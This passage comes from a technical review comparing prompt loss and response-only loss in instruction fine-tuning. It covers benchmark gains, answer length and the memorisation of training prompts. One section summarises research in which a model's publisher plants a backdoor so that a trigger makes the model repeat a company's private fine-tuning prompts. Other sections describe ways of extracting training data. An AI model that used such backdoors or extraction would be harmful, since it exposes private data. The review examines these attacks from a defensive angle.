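| Response-only loss | 0.01 | 48.81 | 2.58 |
| Response-only loss | 0.1 | 48.77 | 2.44 |
| Response-only loss | 1 | 49.26 | 0.06 |
| Instruction modelling | 0 | 49.60 | 2.47 |

At a strength of 1, the penalty preserved the model's scores on standard tasks but almost completely prevented it from learning to answer instructions. At 0.1 or below, the penalty had almost no effect on those scores. Instruction modelling scored better on the standard tasks and still produced a usable chat model, so it was the better choice among the settings tried.

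The researchers conclude that this kind of penalty can't easily solve the overfitting problem. But they tested no strengths between 0.1 and 1, the range in which the results changed abruptly. On Dolly 9k, where response-only training lowered standard-task scores much more than it did on LIMA, they report results only for a strength of 1. A strength of 0.3, for example, might have prevented much of the damage while still letting the model learn to answer.

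Huerta-Enochian and Ko left this penalty out because of the memory and computation it requires. Calculating it takes predictions from both the pretrained model and the model being trained for every training example. Prompt loss needs no second model, which is a practical advantage even if a well-tuned penalty would work as well.

### Noise on the input

NEFTune, the noise-based method, was a stronger competitor. It raised the AlpacaEval 1.0 win rate by an average of 3.1 points over the seven datasets that Shi and colleagues used, compared with 4.6 for instruction modelling. On standard tasks, the average gain was 0.25 points for NEFTune and 1.4 for instruction modelling. Instruction modelling had the higher AlpacaEval 2.0 score on six of the seven datasets, but the higher MT-Bench score on only four.

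On AlpacaEval 1.0, adding NEFTune raised the win rate by an average of 6.6 points when the model was trained with instruction modelling, about twice its effect with response-only loss. If both methods worked by reducing the same overfitting, adding one to the other should have helped less than using it alone, so they probably help in partly different ways. Longer answers could be one of those ways, but the paper's length comparisons don't cover NEFTune.

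### Fewer passes and lower learning rates

The simplest ways to reduce overfitting are to stop training earlier or use a lower learning rate, but neither has been thoroughly tested as a substitute for prompt loss. Shi and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout. They varied the number of passes but plotted results only for two or more, and a single pass might already be enough for a dataset of 13,533 very short responses.

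Huerta-Enochian and Ko kept both settings from the original Alpaca project. That project trained on data with long responses, so its settings may cause overfitting on AlpacaDataShort, where a response-only model reached a BLEU score near 80 on its training responses. Training that model for one pass, or at half the learning rate, would give a fairer baseline.

### Why short references teach short answers

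A model learns when to stop from the end marker in each training response. Responses in Less MMLU Chat average 8.2 tokens, so about one response token in eight is followed by the end marker. In LIMA, where responses average 443 tokens, about one in 440 is.

A model that learned only these average rates would have about a 0.2% chance of writing an answer longer than 50 tokens after training on Less MMLU Chat, and an 89% chance after training on LIMA. A real model also takes the question into account, so it may still write a longer answer when asked for an essay. But if almost all the training responses are short, it has few long answers to learn from, and its answers to open-ended questions may be too brief to be useful.

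Prompt loss could weaken this effect. The end marker makes up around 12% of the loss terms in Less MMLU Chat with response-only loss, but only about 0.4% if the loss also covers the prompts. Each prompt token is also an example of text continuing, which could make the model less likely to stop. The role markers may keep this from affecting the model's answers.

The effect should be stronger in AlpacaDataShort because many of its prompts contain a full-length assistant answer. Consistent with this, Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that the models' answers to AlpacaEval's instructions generally got longer as the prompt weight rose.

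Shi and colleagues found that answers were about equally long with either loss on samples of Tülu 2 ranging from 10% of the data to all of it. Instruction modelling also did not consistently produce longer answers for LIMA, Less Tydiqa and the two Dolly subsets over two to ten passes.

These results don't necessarily conflict. In most of the data in the second comparison, responses are longer than prompts, so the trained models should have less of a tendency toward short answers for prompt loss to correct. That comparison includes only Less Tydiqa from the three datasets with the shortest responses relative to their prompts. The length comparisons leave out Less MMLU Chat, which had the largest relative gain on AlpacaEval 1.0.

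### How much of the AlpacaEval gain could be length?

Length alone can change an AlpacaEval score by more than any gain from prompt loss. When Dubois and colleagues asked the same model to be either concise or detailed, its win rate varied by about 41 points. The largest gain in the main experiments by Shi and colleagues was about 9 points, and Huerta-Enochian and Ko found a difference of about 20 points between the best and worst prompt weights. A large enough increase in length could therefore explain all of either gain.

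Huerta-Enochian and Ko give two reasons to doubt that longer answers explain all of the gains in AlpacaEval scores. The scores rose almost steadily with the prompt weight, while answer length did not. Their judge, Mixtral, also had a weaker length preference than AlpacaEval's default judge, at 0.63 compared with 0.75. If this is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the longer answer, Mixtral still favours longer answers. Length could also cause most of a gain without rising every time the score does.

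Dolly 9k provides the best evidence that prompt loss can improve answers without lengthening them. It had the largest gain in win rate of the seven main datasets, and the advantage held from two to ten passes without a consistent increase in length. Length bias is more likely to explain the gains on Less MMLU Chat and AlpacaDataShort, where response-only loss trains the model to give very short answers.

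Even there, a gain from longer answers may be real. If a user asks for travel advice and the model replies with two words, a full paragraph is better. The judge's bias becomes a problem when the shorter answer was already adequate. A developer who wants longer answers could also get them more directly by adding some long responses to the training data.

Length-controlled win rates would help to separate better answers from longer ones, but the AlpacaEval results from Shi et al. and from Huerta-Enochian and Ko are ordinary win rates. Shi et al. used AlpacaEval 2.0 for some results, but its length correction is a separate calculation. Huerta-Enochian and Ko published their models and the models' test answers, so other researchers could compare answers of similar length or apply a length correction without retraining.

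## Whether models memorise the prompts they are trained on

Fine-tuning prompts can contain material that someone wants to keep private, such as a patient's name in a letter or a set of questions that took months to write. The available evidence suggests that masking this material out of the loss greatly reduces the risk that a model memorises it, but that evidence comes from very few experiments. Developers often assume that masking prevents memorisation entirely.

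Memorisation here can mean that training makes the prompts more probable, enables the model to reproduce them word for word, or leads it to reveal their content in its responses.

A prompt can become much more probable without the model ever reproducing it. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 5%, so the whole prompt has a probability of about 1 in $10^{26}$. Doubling the probability of every token makes the prompt a million times more likely, but 1 in $10^{20}$ is still too unlikely for anyone to see the model write it. At 95% per token, the model would write it more than a third of the time.

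Reproduction doesn't always show memorisation either, because a model might write "What is the capital of France?" without having seen it in fine-tuning. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a measure, exposure, which avoids this problem. Researchers insert a random number into the training data, then rank it against all the other numbers they could have inserted, by the probability the model assigns to each. A six-digit number that ranks first out of a million has an exposure of $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 20 bits, and one that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1 bit. The paper found that models can memorise rare details while their loss on new data is still falling, so stopping before a model overfits isn't a reliable safeguard.

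### How a masked prompt can still leave a trace

Response-only loss does not directly train a model to predict the prompt, but it can change the prompt's probability through the shared weights. At each response position, a training step raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others in proportion to their probabilities. This mostly lowers the scores of words that are common in users' questions but rare in responses. The same output layer also predicts the prompt, so questions could become less probable. Changes in earlier layers could add to this effect or reverse it.

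Responses can also quote the prompt. If a summary of a letter repeats the patient's name, the loss includes the name in the summary, even though it excludes the letter itself. The pressure to memorise the name is probably weak, because the model can copy it from the letter. If it copies the name with a probability of 99%, the gradient on the name's score is −0.01, compared with −0.99 if it had to guess and gave the name a probability of 1%.

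A model could also use a detail in the prompt as a cue for a memorised response. For example, if a patient's name is the best clue to the diagnosis in the reference response, the model may learn to link the two. Someone who enters the name might then get the diagnosis, even if the model could never produce the name unprompted. Masking the prompt doesn't prevent this, because the diagnosis is part of the response.

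### Prompt probability before and after training

Chatterjee and colleagues found that response-only training on Tülu 2 made the training prompts less probable. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, training with the best-scoring weights from their grid raised the probability of the prompts to roughly that of the responses.

Mistral was the exception. Its best setting gave prompts a weight of zero, and the model assigned them almost the same probability as it did under ordinary response-only loss. This fits the explanation that the prompt loss caused the rise in the other two models.

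These measurements don't show whether the models memorised particular prompts. A model that had only learned how Tülu 2 prompts are usually written would also give them a higher probability. The team trained on less than half of the collection, so the remaining prompts would make a good comparison. If the training prompts became more probable than similar unseen prompts, that would be evidence of memorisation. A few completely memorised prompts could still go unnoticed in an average.

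### Do less probable prompts mean worse comprehension?

Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that the fall in prompt probability might damage a model's ability to understand instructions, and so lower its score on tests such as IFEval, but they did not test this directly. Understanding a question is a different task from predicting it, and a model can respond well to a question that it would have been very unlikely to write.

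Their own results give some reason for doubt. Response-only training on Tülu 2 made Mistral assign lower probability to the prompts, but greatly raised its average benchmark score. The score might have risen even more if the prompts had not become less probable, but adding prompt loss lowered Mistral's score on this dataset.

Across the five models, those that gave the training prompts a higher probability tended to do best with a higher prompt weight, with a correlation of 0.5. One might expect the opposite if poor prediction of prompts were the main problem. With only five models, though, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 45% of the time.

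Robustness to rewording may also be a sign of comprehension, but full-sequence loss reduced it in most cases. A more direct test would be to ask the trained models questions about the content of many prompts. If the hypothesis is right, accuracy should fall most on the prompts whose probability fell most.

### Recovering training prompts with and without the mask

In a security study, *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) directly compare prompt recovery with and without the mask. They consider a company that fine-tunes a freely available model on private data, and show that the model's publisher could have given it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. After the company's fine-tuning, triggering the backdoor makes the model repeat the company's training prompts.

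In the main experiments, the researchers computed the loss on all tokens, which is the default for chats in TRL. They fine-tuned each model for five passes through 5,000 examples. In the most successful test that didn't assume prior knowledge of the private data, the model reproduced 76.3% of the training prompts exactly.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues repeat one experiment with the prompts masked during the company's fine-tuning. It uses Qwen2.5-7B and examples from Dolly. They score each output by how much of its beginning matches a training prompt:

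$$\text{match ratio} = \frac{2 \times \text{length of the shared beginning}}{\text{length of the prompt} + \text{length of the output}}$$

An exact copy scores 100%. The table also gives BLEU scores. "Best of ten" is the highest score among ten outputs, averaged over the test requests.

| Backdoor | Loss on prompts | Mean match ratio | Best of ten | Mean BLEU | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
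| No | Yes | 13.4 | 27.4 | 5.0 | 16.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 29.8 | 63.5 | 24.5 | 58.1 |
| Yes | No | 5.2 | 14.3 | 0.9 | 4.0 |

Masking reduced the mean match ratio of the backdoored model by more than four fifths. The remaining 5.2% may not reflect any memorisation, because the test supplies the first word of the prompt. If a 20-token output shares only its first token with a 20-token training prompt, it scores 5%. The score of a backdoored model that had never trained on Dolly would show how much of the 5.2% is chance.

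Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can't memorise masked prompts, but their result supports only the weaker claim that masking stopped this method from recovering the prompts. They studied one model and one dataset, and measured only what the model wrote as the assistant.

A model may retain more information about its training prompts than appears in its replies. In another experiment, the researchers compared the distribution of words after "Please" when a model wrote a user's message with the distribution when it tried to repeat a training prompt as the assistant. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it. Both models had trained with loss on the prompts, but the backdoored one could make more use of what it had learned when it replied. To check whether a masked model also retains hidden information, researchers could measure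 the probability it gives the training prompts in the user's part of the conversation.

The paper's abstract says that none of the defences it investigated was satisfactory. That seems too pessimistic, since masking the loss on prompt tokens almost eliminated recovery in the appendix and is already standard practice. The paper uses the masked run to explain why the attack works and doesn't count it as a defence. It gives no benchmark scores for the masked model, but there is little reason to expect response-only training to cause an unusual loss of quality.

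Other changes to training did less to prevent recovery. Recovery was about as good when the company trained only small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, and more passes through the data generally improved it. Recovery was also better with larger models. The mean match ratio was 49.2% for Qwen2.5-32B and 29.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

### Chat models that write user queries

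Chat models can also write the user's side of a conversation. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that a model given only the marker that opens a user's turn will continue with a plausible query. They used two Llama 3 chat models to generate 4 million queries with responses to train other models.

They say this works even when a model's developers masked the instructions during fine-tuning, and suggest that the model retains an "implicit memorization of instruction distributions". They offer this as a hypothesis and don't measure it. The fine-tuning data for Llama 3's chat models is private, so outsiders can't check how closely the generated queries resemble it.

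A model could produce plausible user queries without having memorised its training prompts. The base model has seen a huge number of questions in pretraining, and response-only training could teach it which subjects tend to follow the user marker. Some pretraining data may also include chat logs in the same format.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They generated a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter model and searched its 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each. Very few matched almost word for word, but many were close in meaning, as measured by a model that represents texts as vectors. One generated arithmetic question was identical to the training question except for the four wrong answer options.

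It's hard to tell how much of this similarity comes from memorising the fine-tuning prompts. The researchers compared each question and answer together, so a close match could come partly from the answer. They also found that a training example was more likely to reappear if earlier stages of training had included similar examples. When they generated text without the user marker, the average similarity to the closest fine-tuning example fell only from 0.892 to 0.857. A comparison with unused examples from the same sources would show what similarity to expect without memorisation. The researchers didn't consider whether OLMo 2's fine-tuning loss covered the prompts, so their analysis can't show what masking would have changed.

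Their experiment on reinforcement learning is more relevant to masking. In this training, the model generates its own solutions to questions, and a reward for correct answers determines which solutions become more probable. The questions are only context, as they are under response-only loss. Even so, Open-Reasoner-Zero assigned many training questions a higher probability than the Qwen2.5 model it started from did. For some, the probability rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. The trained model also reproduced some questions exactly.

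For a 40-token question, that rise would mean the typical probability per token went from 53% to 75%. If the figure of $10^{-5}$ applies to text generated after the same opening, the question should appear about once in the 100,000 samples the researchers drew.

One possible reason is that solutions often restate the problem. In the paper's example of polynomial division, the solution begins by repeating both polynomials. The model may also have learned to give higher probability to any mathematics question in this format, or the same questions may have been in its pretraining data. The researchers didn't report the change in probability for similar questions outside the training set. Still, the result shows that training on responses can raise the probability of prompts, the opposite of what Chatterjee and colleagues found with supervised fine-tuning on Tülu 2.

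### Names that appear only in the input

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied whether models memorise personal data that appears in the prompts but not in the reference responses. They fine-tuned models to classify synthetic financial documents, extract information from German pathology reports, and write follow-up plans from hospital discharge summaries. They then gave the models text from the training documents that stopped just before a person's name and checked whether the models continued with the correct name.

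The table shows how many names Llama 3.2 1B completed correctly when it always chose the most probable next token.

| Training documents | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic financial documents | 3,402 | 3,601 |
| Pathology reports | 0 | 0 |
| Discharge summaries | 1 | 0.8 (mean of five runs) |

Most of the correct completions are not the result of fine-tuning, because the base model produced almost as many. It may have guessed common names or used clues in the preceding text. On the financial documents, the number of different names even fell slightly after fine-tuning, from 1,758 to 1,720.

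Giving the model the first letter of each name made the test on discharge summaries more sensitive. The paper's main table shows a rise from 25 correct completions to 91 in one run, but the other four runs gave between 29 and 36. Across all five runs, the number of different names averaged 14.0, compared with 15 for the base model, so the fine-tuned models were mainly repeating a few names more often. On the same test, correct completions rose after fine-tuning in four of the seven models and fell in the other three, all of which have at least 4 billion parameters.

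The model assigned higher probability to the names in the discharge summaries after fine-tuning. This could be partly because the model learned how German clinical documents are written, including where names usually occur. A comparison with names from documents outside the training set would help separate this general learning from memorisation.

It isn't certain that the loss excluded the documents. Szep and colleagues say that the personal data was absent from the "training targets", which suggests response-only loss but could mean only that the reference responses didn't contain it. There is also some indirect evidence that the documents were masked. Names in document headers were among the most frequent names, yet the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. If the loss had covered the documents, the model should have learned these repeated names early.

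If the loss did exclude the documents, the study is mildly reassuring about masking. But without a matching run that included them in the loss, it can't show how much the mask helped.

The reference responses also affected what the models revealed. The team had replaced names in the follow-up plans with placeholders, and after training, the number of placeholders in the model's test output rose from 1,788 to 4,507. The model had learned to write a placeholder where a name might otherwise appear, which reduces leakage but does not necessarily remove the name from the model's memory.

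### Protecting private prompts

Masking is a sensible precaution for private prompts, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay private. The model still trains on any names or confidential text repeated in the responses, and masking only helps if the training code applies it, which TRL doesn't do by default for chats.

Removing personal data before training is safer because it protects both prompts and responses, whichever loss the developer uses. But finding every name can be difficult, and some tasks depend on the details a developer would want to remove.

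Differential privacy formally limits how much any one training example can affect the model. It caps each example's contribution to the gradient and adds random noise. The resulting loss in quality can vary greatly. In Szep and colleagues' test on discharge summaries, the method lowered the average task score from 0.719 to 0.701 and the average number of correct completions with a first-letter hint from 45.6 to 27.3. When Zhang and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, the mean match ratio fell from 50.9% to at most 1.3%, but accuracy on new problems also fell, from 14.0% to at most 4.6%.

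Neither study tests how much a small prompt loss weight increases the risk of memorisation. This matters for developers who want to use a weight such as 0.01 or 0.1 to improve performance on short-response data. Researchers could insert random numbers into the prompts, train models with several weights including zero, and measure each number's exposure. Because the numbers are random, pretraining couldn't explain a high exposure. The run with a weight of zero would show whether a model can memorise prompt tokens that are masked from the loss.
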